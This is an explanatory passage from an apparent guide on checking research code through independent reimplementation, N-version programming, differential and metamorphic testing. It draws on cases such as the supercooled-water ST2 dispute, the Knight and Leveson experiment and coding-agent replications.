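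Even when a reimplementation reliably disagrees with the original results, someone usually has to read the code to find the fault. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), the agent Claude Code implemented algorithms from their descriptions in papers and compared its results with the published tables. The comparison exposed errors in formulas, but the agent also had to inspect the original code to resolve discrepancies between a paper and its implementation.

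A long dispute over supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point, shows what can happen when code is unavailable. Some physicists suspected that at very low temperatures water has two liquid forms, one denser than the other. Simulations can test this by calculating the liquid's free energy at each density. Each stable or temporarily stable form appears as a basin in the free energy, so two basins would mean two liquids.

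According to Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018), two groups used the same model of the forces between water molecules, known as ST2, so their results should have been identical. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found two basins, but David Limmer and David Chandler at Berkeley found only one. In *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2011), Limmer and Chandler argued that the supposed second liquid was really ice.

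The groups first followed much of the procedure above. They compared methods and agreed to exchange static configurations (fixed arrangements of molecules) to confirm that both programs used the same model. But they still could not explain the difference, and relations broke down after the Princeton group published new results in 2012.

The Berkeley researchers' main explanation was that the Princeton simulations were too short, so slowly forming ice looked like a second liquid. The Princeton group hired Jeremy Palmer, who helped make its code three or four times faster, but the longer runs still showed no ice. Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues (2014) also reported finding two liquids with each of six sampling techniques. This was good evidence that the Princeton result did not depend on one faulty technique, but it could not show what had gone wrong at Berkeley.

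Palmer had suggested publicly in 2013 that the Berkeley code contained a bug, and his group asked for the code later that year. They received it only in 2016, after Chandler had written in *Nature* that the scripts were available on request and the Princeton group had appealed to the journal's editors. Limmer told *Physics Today* that he had been willing to share the code but lacked the time and staff to prepare it for outsiders. Once Palmer had the code, he needed about a week to find three or four places where a bug might be, and testing them took a few months.

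The fault was in a method for speeding up the simulation. The Berkeley program gave the molecules random velocities, let them move for a short time, and accepted or rejected the new arrangement according to a standard rule. This rule is valid only if the starting velocities follow the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the spread of velocities that physics predicts at a given temperature. The program broke this condition, as Palmer, Poole and colleagues describe in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*. When the target was 300 kelvin, the molecules moved from place to place as if they were at about 597 kelvin and rotated as if at about 3 kelvin. Because these average to 300, checking the total kinetic energy at the start would not have revealed the error.

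Exchanging static configurations could not have exposed the fault, because a fixed arrangement of molecules has no velocities. The groups had compared a part of the programs that was working. Comparing a later intermediate result would have helped. Palmer, Poole and colleagues show that the Berkeley program gave the wrong average energy for ST2 water at ordinary pressure, where the Princeton program agreed with a third program written by other researchers. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018) adds that three standard consistency checks easily detect the error, but running them required the code.

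The original Berkeley code reproduced the published result of one liquid. When the Princeton group corrected only how the code drew the starting velocities, the same code produced two. This test was decisive because many programs contain mistakes that do not affect the result in question, and it showed that this mistake did.

Limmer disputed the conclusion, telling Physics Today that a program can sample correctly without starting from any particular velocities. Palmer, Poole and colleagues agree that other velocity distributions are possible, but point out that each needs its own acceptance rule, and that the Berkeley program had kept the standard one. Their account comes from one side of the dispute, but other groups have since confirmed the Princeton calculations. These results don't settle whether real water has two liquid forms, because the ST2 model only approximates water.

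Palmer also told Physics Today that nobody could have reproduced the Berkeley algorithm from the published paper. The paper had left out the step that contained the fault. The mismatch was obvious in 2011, but the Princeton group could not find its cause until 2016 and published its explanation in 2018.

### Rewriting the probe experiment

A second author would probably expose errors A and E, provided that the specification names the layer and the strength of regularisation. The two authors should compare activations and probe weights as well as final scores. Neighbouring layers often contain similar information, so a probe trained on the wrong one might score 90% instead of 91%, and nobody would investigate. The activations, however, would differ for every statement. Similarly, ignoring the regularisation setting might barely change the accuracy but would change the probe's weights.

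Error D is the same kind of error as the worst one in Tran and Dang's study. If the second author uses different software for the baseline, or remembers to request the chat template, comparing the exact text each implementation sends to the model will reveal the difference. If both authors use the same software with the same defaults, both baselines will probably lack the template.

A reimplementation will reveal error C if the specification explains the label N, because the second author will then leave out the unverified statements and the two versions will have different numbers of false ones. If the specification doesn't explain N, the second author has to guess what it means, like the agents that had to guess the code for Democrats.

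A reimplementation may also give a first hint of error F. Different software usually produces different random numbers from the same seed, so the second version may split the statements differently and find a smaller gap between probe and baseline. The smaller gap is easy to mistake for a bug in one of the programs.

Error B is the most likely to go undetected. If the specification calls for a random split of the statements, a careful second author will implement one. Both probes will then score too high, and the two versions will agree.

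## Does agreement between two implementations show that both are right?

If two versions of the probe experiment both report 91%, the researcher has more reason to believe the number. How much more depends on whether the two authors tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers call a mistake that appears in both versions a common-mode error. Comparing the versions doesn't reveal such an error, because both give the same wrong result.

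### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two authors each write a version of the same 1,000 pipelines, and each gets 10% of them wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that two wrong versions of a pipeline always give the same wrong answer. If the authors' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely, both will get about 10 pipelines wrong (10% of 10%) and about 810 right, and they will disagree on the other 180. They will agree on about 820 pipelines, of which about 10 are wrong, so when two versions agree, there is about a 1.2% chance that both are wrong.

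Errors may also overlap more than this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two versions with error rates p₁ and p₂, whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two implementations each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 55 pipelines in 1,000.

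| Correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 10 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 55 | 90 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |

Each author is wrong about 100 pipelines in every row of the table. A researcher who sees only the disagreements might think the authors with correlated errors are more careful, because they disagree half as often.

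When an experiment reports a precise number, two wrong implementations won't always agree. If one author saves the wrong layer and the other forgets the regularisation, their probes will probably get slightly different scores. Two versions that match to the last digit are therefore unlikely to contain unrelated mistakes. But a shared misreading can give both the same wrong number, so common-mode errors are almost the only ones left to worry about after an exact match.

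### Why separate authors fail together

Two authors who never communicate can still make correlated errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this by imagining a large population of programmers who could each write the same program. Some share θ of them would get a given input wrong, and θ can be thought of as the difficulty of that input. Two programmers picked at random will both fail on it with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

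P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the chance that both implementations would fail if their errors were independent. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs.

For example, if 10% of programmers get each input wrong, the variance across inputs is zero and two programmers fail together on 1% of inputs. Now suppose that nobody gets 80% of the inputs wrong, but half of all programmers get each of the other 20% wrong. The average programmer still fails on 10% of inputs, but two programmers fail together on 5%, because they find the same inputs hard, even though neither has influenced the other.

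On average, two programmers from the same population fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, because a variance cannot be negative. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. One way to reduce joint failures is to draw the programmers from different populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who use different methods and showed that this makes joint failure less likely.

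Majority voting is also less reliable when some inputs are harder than others. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would be wrong on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, the vote needs 17 versions to be that reliable. If more than half of all programs would fail on an input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it.

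Eckhardt and Lee considered a program that runs on millions of inputs, whereas an experiment usually runs on one dataset. For experiment code, it is more useful to consider how hard each programming decision is. Almost everyone can read a table of numbers correctly, but many people will misread an unexplained code in one of its columns.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Its promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

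Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to apply 15 mostly geometric conditions to simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

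The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. In one pair, with a program from each university, one program failed on 2,297 inputs and the other on 936. By chance, they should have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

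About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood some geometry and numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment.

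### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected this conclusion. They argued that the experiment was a small class project with too little testing and no prescribed development method. In their own experiment at UCLA, which used a stricter process, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

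In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They thought the UCLA specification, which was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, left the programmers little room to differ.

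Their best evidence was a larger experiment led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 programs by a process similar to UCLA's. The researchers who analysed it, including one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This makes it hard to attribute the 1986 result to careless students.

Testing may make the remaining errors more alike. After accepting the UCLA programs, the critics found five more faults by testing, two of which were identical. These numbers are tiny, but Knight and Leveson cite another experiment in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. A programmer who misunderstands the geometry will probably write tests that contain the same misunderstanding.

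Failures that are not independent can still be rare enough for redundancy to be worthwhile. In 1997 Hatton argued in *IEEE Software* that three ordinary versions with a majority vote would be more reliable than one excellent version that took the same total effort. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average program failed on 698 inputs in a million, about 19 times as many as the 37 on which the average group of three failed when taking a majority vote.

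Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated these figures but disputed Hatton's claim that the advantage grows as the individual versions improve. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced failures only two- to fivefold in the four conditions where single versions were most reliable, compared with 12-fold and 64-fold in the other two. Littlewood and his colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance how much a vote will help.

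### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models, and asked each combination for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and they then tested those 48 on a million random inputs.

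| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 698 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' versions were more reliable, but they still failed together more often than expected by chance, with 429 joint failures against an expected 115. That ratio understates how similar the faults were, because about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures come from the worst version, which failed so often that it was bound to overlap with others. Among the Pascal versions alone, Ron and colleagues expected three joint failures and found 419.

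Most of the faulty versions got the same geometry wrong. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the triangle has an obtuse angle. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

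Two faulty versions often failed on exactly the same inputs, even when they came from different agent systems or were written in different programming languages. This happened in 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems and in 81 of 146 pairs in different languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across every group of three that Ron and colleagues tried. The worst version accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three versions share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. By contrast, none of the 11 Codex versions that passed the acceptance tests ever failed.

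One specification could be unusual, so a broader study helps. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then compared the benefit of majority voting with the benefit it would have had if the solutions had failed independently.

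Groups of three solutions achieved 0.43 of that benefit, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the solutions came from one model, the figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Using several programming languages helped a little. Varying the prompt, including asking for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. Even the best pairing of models was slightly less reliable than the best single model, at 0.97 compared with 0.98.

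Solutions that failed in different ways often had the same fault. For one problem, 34 faulty solutions between them failed 16 different sets of tests, but most had tried to answer a question about a grid from totals such as its dimensions, ignoring the layout. So two versions that give different wrong answers may still come from the same misunderstanding.

Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all the models solved, and they did not test the largest models. Their numbers may not apply to current agents, but the advantage of mixing models probably does.

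### How much a different model helps

It isn't clear whether errors will become more or less alike as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models were less like those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. It also reports more shared errors among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is consistent with the contest results.

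Choosing a second model from a different family helps less if that model is also less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of open models accepted the same false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activations.

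The formula for joint error explains how this can happen. Suppose the first author is wrong 10% of the time. A second author from the same family, also wrong 10% of the time and with a correlation of 0.36, will share an error with the first in 4.2% of cases. A second author from another family, wrong 20% of the time and with a correlation of 0.26, will share one in 5.1%. A researcher should therefore choose a second model that is both accurate and from a different family.

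### Two routes to 932

In all these experiments, each author at least interpreted the specification separately. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a pipeline in which two versions also shared the interpretation. The pipeline compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak's and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT). Among other things, it counted the objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as no longer in orbit.

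The pipeline computed this count and six others by two methods. One was a Python program that read the catalogue files. The other converted the data into a graph of 2.3 million linked facts and counted the contradictions with SPARQL, a language for querying such graphs. A final program compared the results and would report an error if the two methods disagreed on any count. All seven counts matched. Both methods found 932 contradictions, although the best available count is 220.

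The error came from how the pipeline interpreted GCAT's status codes. The pipeline had a list of codes that meant an object was gone, and treated every other code as meaning the object was still in orbit. But a GCAT code names the event that ended one phase of an object's history, which may not be its final fate. GCAT's record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends when it docked with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both records are correct, but the pipeline counted them as a contradiction. Objects that had docked with or been attached to something else made up 500 of the 932.

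The Python program and the program that built the graph imported the list of status codes and the file-loading functions from the same module, so the two routes always interpreted a status code the same way. Two other counts were also wrong on both routes. One was 900 instead of 622, because nobody had downloaded one of GCAT's four main files, and the other was 1,104 instead of 1,094.

In another check, a tool for validating the graph reported 3,564 problems, the sum of six of the seven counts. The total had to match because the tool had counted the same items in the same graph, though Rovai at first took the match as confirmation.

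Rovai went over the data a second time because the results "felt thin", and found the errors. Reading GCAT's documentation and breaking down the unexplained contradictions led to a corrected count of 261. This count was also wrong because it treated objects that had exploded or collided as destroyed. Many of them are still in orbit, including Cosmos 2251 and Iridium 33, which collided in 2009, according to a GCAT file of later events that the pipeline had never read. Using this file removed 42 objects from the count and added one, giving 220.

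By then Rovai had automated three checks based on the first error, but none flagged the second. One looked for unclassified codes, but the codes for explosions and collisions had now been given the wrong classification. Another looked for missing files, but covered only the part of GCAT's index that lists its main catalogues. The third printed a table in which the suspicious objects stood out, but Rovai read it as support for the correction. A later line-by-line reading of the definitions exposed the mistake.

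Even 220 may not be exactly right. A different GCAT file gives 219, and 208 objects appear in both counts. If the original program had used a more cautious rule, counting an object only when it recognised the code, it would have come close from the start, finding 208 contradictions, all of them genuine.

### Asking a model for an independent check

Rovai also tested whether a language model would write an independent check if asked to. Rovai showed three Claude models the defective Python code and asked them to write a second program for the same count. Some prompts asked simply for a second path, some asked for an "independent" one, and some forbade the models to share code with the original.

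In 72 of 75 trials, the new program returned 932. In 30 of the trials, the prompt also contained GCAT's definitions of the status codes, which were enough to show that docking is not a final fate. The new program still returned 932 in 29 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one program whose comments correctly explained that an exploded object continues as debris and that an object may survive a collision. But the program grouped the codes for explosion and collision with docking and compared that group with CelesTrak's records the same way the defective code did.

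Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the original mistake. It stopped with an error and listed the codes that nobody had classified.

These trials don't show how an author who hadn't seen the defective code would perform, because every model had seen it. They also covered only one task and one company's models, which could not look anything up. But a busy researcher might well paste a script into a prompt and ask for an independent check. The result would look like separate work, with new variable names and comments about the documentation, but it would probably agree with the original even if the original was wrong.

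### What has to be separate

Keeping two implementations separate helps only in the parts where there might be a mistake. Rovai's two routes used different languages and data structures but shared the one part that was wrong. Using different software stacks, as Tran and Dang did, can expose faults in the arithmetic or the framework, but not an error in a definition that both stacks import.

| What to separate | What sharing it can hide | How to verify the separation |
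|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A misread code, label or unit | List everything that both versions import, then test how each version treats each code |
| Data loading | Missing files and dropped rows | Compare the files that each version opened and its row counts with the provider's own index and totals |
| Sources | A mistake in the first author's summary of the data | Check the second author's logs for the original documentation |
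| Model family | Mistakes typical of one model | Record the exact model behind each version |

Separating the sources is the easiest of these to overlook. In an independent reimplementation, the first author usually writes the specification, so a misreading in it can carry over to every later version. The second author should therefore also have the data provider's documentation and check the specification's definitions against it. Errors can still get through, since Rovai's first correction came from reading the documentation and was still wrong.

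A program can list shared imports, and Rovai's audit found that both routes imported the same four sets of codes and two loading functions. But an audit of imports will miss a definition that the second author has copied by hand. To find such copies, Rovai ran the models' programs on an invented catalogue, in which the number of objects doubled from one combination of status code and CelesTrak record to the next (1, 2, 4 and so on). Only one set of combinations can add up to any given total, so you can tell from a program's total which combinations it counted. All 72 programs that returned 932 counted the same combinations as the code they were supposed to check.

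A simpler test is to change one definition in the first version, for example by moving a status code to a different group, and run both versions again. If both results change, the versions share that definition. If only the first result changes, they do not share that code, although both authors may still have misread the documentation in the same way.

### Two readings of the letter N

In error C, the probe experiment's author took N to mean "no" when it stands for "not verified". If the second author imports the first author's loading function, both versions will count the unverified statements as false. They will give the same number of false statements and probably the same accuracy, just as the two routes both gave 932.

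If the second author writes a new loading function but has no explanation of the labels, the result depends on how people tend to guess. Suppose 60% of authors would wrongly take N to mean "no". If they guess independently, two authors will both make this mistake 36% of the time. The majority will be wrong 65% of the time with three authors and 68% with five. Writing more versions would therefore make the wrong reading look better supported.

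If the specification says that N means "false", the problem is worse, because every careful author will follow it. The second author should work out what T, F and N mean from the dataset's documentation before reading how the specification treats them. If the documentation does not explain N, the author can read twenty statements labelled N. Some will probably be obviously true, which would be very odd if N meant "false".

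## When can outputs be compared without rewriting the whole pipeline?

Researchers often don't need to write a second program because they already have something to compare against, such as an old version of the pipeline, another library that runs the same model, or the same code running on one processor instead of eight. Differential testing means giving two such programs or configurations the same input and investigating any difference in output. As with a reimplementation, the researcher doesn't need to know the correct answer.

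### The old program as oracle

The simplest comparison is between the outputs of an old version of a program and a new one. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects in which research groups used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite their software. One team rebuilt STAR, a program that matches short stretches of sequenced genetic material to their places in a genome. The original has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and nobody actively maintains it.

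The team ran both programs on 10,000 short reads from yeast. The programs agreed on the location and several other output fields for 99.815% of single-end reads and 99.883% of paired-end reads. This is good evidence that the new program does what STAR does on yeast, but it isn't evidence that STAR is right, because a faithful rewrite copies the original's mistakes. Yeast reads may also never reach code that matters for human genomes. About one in 540 single-end reads got a different result, and the agreement rate alone can't show whether those differences are harmless ties or a bug.

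Such a comparison can miss errors, as it did in a rewrite of bayesm, a statistics package. In the first version of one method, the agent used the reciprocal of the intended value for a control parameter. The calculation itself also contained a mistake, which the agreement tests missed and the researchers found only when they ran the program on thousands of synthetic datasets with known results.

Philip Ewels, who led another of the projects, called coding agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss". Ewels never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work and built a separate set of tests. The field report is based on the participants' own accounts, so it can't show how often such rewrites go wrong.

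### Other pairs

Most pipelines allow several comparisons that don't require a full rewrite. Each can expose faults only in the parts that differ between the versions compared, so an error in a part they share will go undetected.

| Pair | What a difference may expose | What both sides usually share |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new version | An accidental change in behaviour | Mistakes copied from the old version |
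| Two libraries | A fault in either library | The researcher's settings and data |
| Fast and slow path | A faulty optimisation | The definition of the model |
| Training and inference engine | Different probabilities from the same weights | The weights |
| One device and many | Mistakes in dividing the work or combining the results | The code that each device runs |
| One machine and another | Faulty hardware, or different library versions | The program |

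Comparing outputs with a second library can reveal a bug without rewriting the pipeline. *Ekka* describes a bug in vLLM, an engine for running language models quickly, that restricted every layer of Google's Gemma 3 model to a window of nearby text. The model's accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30% without a warning, and the developers spent months on wrong explanations. When both were asked for the price of the same sandwich order, Hugging Face's slower implementation gave a total of $29 and vLLM gave $100.

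Comparing outputs from different machines can expose a chip that computes wrongly. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that some faulty GPUs pass general stress tests but fail only on particular training data. ByteDance therefore reruns the exact workload that went wrong, and has dealt with 40 such incidents this way.

Some pairs of implementations share too much for a comparison of their outputs to be useful. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which comparing CPU and GPU outputs missed 30 of 31 silent bugs that another method had found.

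### Finding the first divergence

When two programs produce different final numbers, something is wrong, but the difference doesn't show where. To find the fault, the researcher compares the programs' intermediate values, as Tran and Dang did when they checked weights and tokens before training.

1. Choose a small set of inputs. Include unusual ones, such as very short and very long texts, because programs often switch to different code for them.
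2. Make everything else equal. Both programs get the same weights and the same data in the same order, with random steps switched off.
3. Run each program twice, to see how much it differs from itself.
4. Run both programs and save intermediate values at matching points, such as the output of each layer.
5. Compare these values from the start of the pipeline onwards. Stop at the first difference that is too large to be rounding and that persists at later points.
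6. Give both versions of the suspect part an identical input and run that part alone. If the outputs still differ, the fault is inside it. If they agree, the part has only magnified a smaller difference from earlier.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automated this for training spread over several GPUs, using a single-GPU version of the same model as the reference. In one bug, the code for dividing the work looked up the wrong entries in the table that turns tokens into vectors. Almost every later layer then looked wrong too, although its code was correct. Giving each layer the same input in both programs left the lookup as the only mismatch.

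Their comparison took one training update and 54 seconds. Someone watching the loss would have waited 4,000 updates, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to see a 3% difference. The system detected all 11 known silent bugs they had reproduced and three new ones.

To compare outputs from two different libraries, someone first has to work out which parts correspond, since one library may do in one step what another does in three. Ekka has a language model match the parts and write code to line up their outputs. On 17 real bugs, its first attempt included the faulty part among three suspects 80% of the time. The benchmark contains only bugs that could be reproduced with reasonable effort, and the method is less suited to faults that depend on request timing, because they leave no stable difference to trace.

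### What a single number hides

*ATTUNE* (2026) measured how much a comparison of one number misses. ATTUNE is an agent that changes training settings to speed up training. As one safeguard, it compares the loss at the start of training with that of the original recipe and allows a difference of up to 5%. All 460 legitimate runs passed. The comparison also caught all five faults in how the model makes or scores its predictions, such as labels shifted by one token, which raised the loss by more than 150%.

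It missed the other nine code faults. Some affected only how training updates the weights, so they could not change this loss, which the program computes before the first update. Another fault shifted the mask that selects which tokens count towards the loss by one token. This changed the loss by 2.0%, about as much as the largest legitimate change, so a tighter tolerance would not have separated the two.

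Wen and colleagues compared the parts of a training run separately. Working with five new models and three training frameworks at Amazon, they found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. They first detected 29 of the silent problems by comparing single parts with a trusted reference, partly because several of these comparisons ran before any training did. But at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that also passed the whole-run checks for stable training.

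In one of these runs, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of some of the model's weight matrices. The matrices were square, so the swap didn't change their shape. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training, and the run passed. An agent reading the code noticed the fault first, and the comparison confirmed it.

### How large a difference matters

Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives 0.2002, the closest the format can get to 0.2. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then subtracting 0.1 gives 0.2012. In the usual 32-bit format, the gap is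 about 65,000 times smaller.

Suppose the probe labels a statement true if its weighted sum is above 0.2005. If one program computes a sum of 0.2002 and another computes 0.2012, they give the statement opposite labels, even though the sums differ by only half a percent and neither program has a bug. Comparing the sums is therefore better than comparing the labels. If some labels differ, the researcher should check that those statements had sums very close to the threshold, because such a small difference can't explain a label that flips when the sum is 0.9.

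The tolerance should come from the noise floor, the difference expected between two correct runs. Jiang, Fu and colleagues estimate it by changing the reference program's input by about one rounding error and measuring how far the change grows from layer to layer. Ekka uses a ratio:

R = ‖target − exact reference‖ / ‖rounded reference − exact reference‖

Here the "exact" reference runs in high precision, and the other two runs use the same low precision. A correct part should have a ratio of about 1, because its error is the same size as the reference's own rounding error. In Ekka's tests, about 99% of correct parts stayed below 1.41 and faulty parts ranged from 3.13 to 1,094, so its threshold of 1.5 looks safe for bugs of this kind.

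The margin is smaller in the system built by Wen and colleagues, which compares gradients and fails a part if its relative difference exceeds four times the noise floor. Runs with no known defect reached 3.44 times the floor. The lowest value among defective runs that failed the check was 4.35 times the floor, but this excludes any defective runs that passed, so it doesn't show that real faults always exceed the limit.

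Measuring the noise between runs can reveal faults that a guessed tolerance would miss. After one interrupted run resumed, its loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, which a 5% tolerance would have accepted. But repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%, so the resumed run was clearly wrong. Its optimizer had not restored its step count.

### Programs that disagree with themselves

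Fixing the seed does not always make a language model's output repeatable. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and so the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which batch a request lands in. In the probe experiment, the baseline's answer to a borderline statement could therefore change even if the code stays the same.

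Researchers can remove much of this variation by using GPU routines that give the same result for an input however it is batched. According to *DiFR* (2025), if they also keep the model, software and device fixed, they can require outputs to match exactly. Any difference is then worth investigating. Comparisons between different software or different kinds of GPU still need a tolerance.

### Two engines in one training loop

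Small numerical differences can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. An inference engine, built for speed, generates the answers. A separate training engine then recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts the weights. Both engines use the same weights, so the probabilities should match.

Training and inference engines often compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) attributes the mismatch to differences in number precision and where each program rounds, in GPU routines, and in the order of additions. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), the mismatch biases the training updates, because the answers are sampled from different probabilities than the training engine assumes. It also leaves the finished weights suited to the training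 engine, although users will run the model on an inference engine.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit, to isolate the effect of mismatch between the two. With ordinary engines, the average difference per token was small, but the probabilities of a few tokens differed by a factor of nearly three. In one answer, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

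A 30-billion-parameter model began to get worse after step 280 when it trained with the ordinary inference engine, and its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching engine, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. The mismatch was the only difference between the two set-ups, so a discrepancy that looks harmless in one comparison can do damage when training repeats it hundreds of times.

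Mistakes as well as rounding can contribute to a mismatch between outputs. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports comparing two engines layer by layer, then replaying suspect layers on identical inputs. This exposed two mistakes. The engines applied a limit on certain values inconsistently, and they loaded one set of numbers at different precisions. The model sends each token to six of its many specialised sub-networks, called experts, so a tiny difference just before that choice can send a token to a different expert, which makes the difference larger.

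Fixing both mistakes reduced the average gap in log-probability by 34% on the 400 tokens with the largest gaps. Training had collapsed at around step 130 before the fixes. It then stayed stable for all 150 steps of the test, which is an encouraging result from a short run.

### Comparing a program with itself

If there is no second program, a researcher can run a metamorphic test, which means running the same program again after a change whose effect on the output is known. For example, swapping the labels "true" and "false" throughout the probe experiment should leave the probe's accuracy the same.

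Gwardys used a metamorphic test to find the bug in GCViT, the image classifier whose output for one image depended on the others in its batch. The test replaces the first item in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the other items stay the same. It works without correct labels or a trained model. Wen and colleagues similarly test the code that exports a trained model. They train for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged, and check that the exported weights exactly equal the originals.

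Reordering the inputs is a useful test for any pipeline that reads a folder of files. Python's standard functions for listing a folder don't guarantee any particular order, so the same script may receive the files in a different order on another computer. If the probe experiment stores the activations for each statement in a separate file and the code pairs files with labels by position, the pairs could be right on the author's laptop and wrong on a cluster. Shuffling the list of files before the pairing would expose the fault, because correct code matches files to labels by name and would produce the same pairs in any order.

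The researcher has to work out what should stay the same. If the code splits the statements by their position in the list, shuffling also changes which ones end up in the test set, and the accuracy will change even if the code is correct. The researcher should therefore fix the split before shuffling. A metamorphic test finds only faults that break the expected relation, so reordering the statements would not reveal that N stands for "not verified".

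### Rules learned from good runs

A correct run can serve as a reference even if it trained a different model on different data. The numbers won't match, but the two runs should share some regularities. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool that learns such regularities from programs believed to be correct, such as official tutorials.

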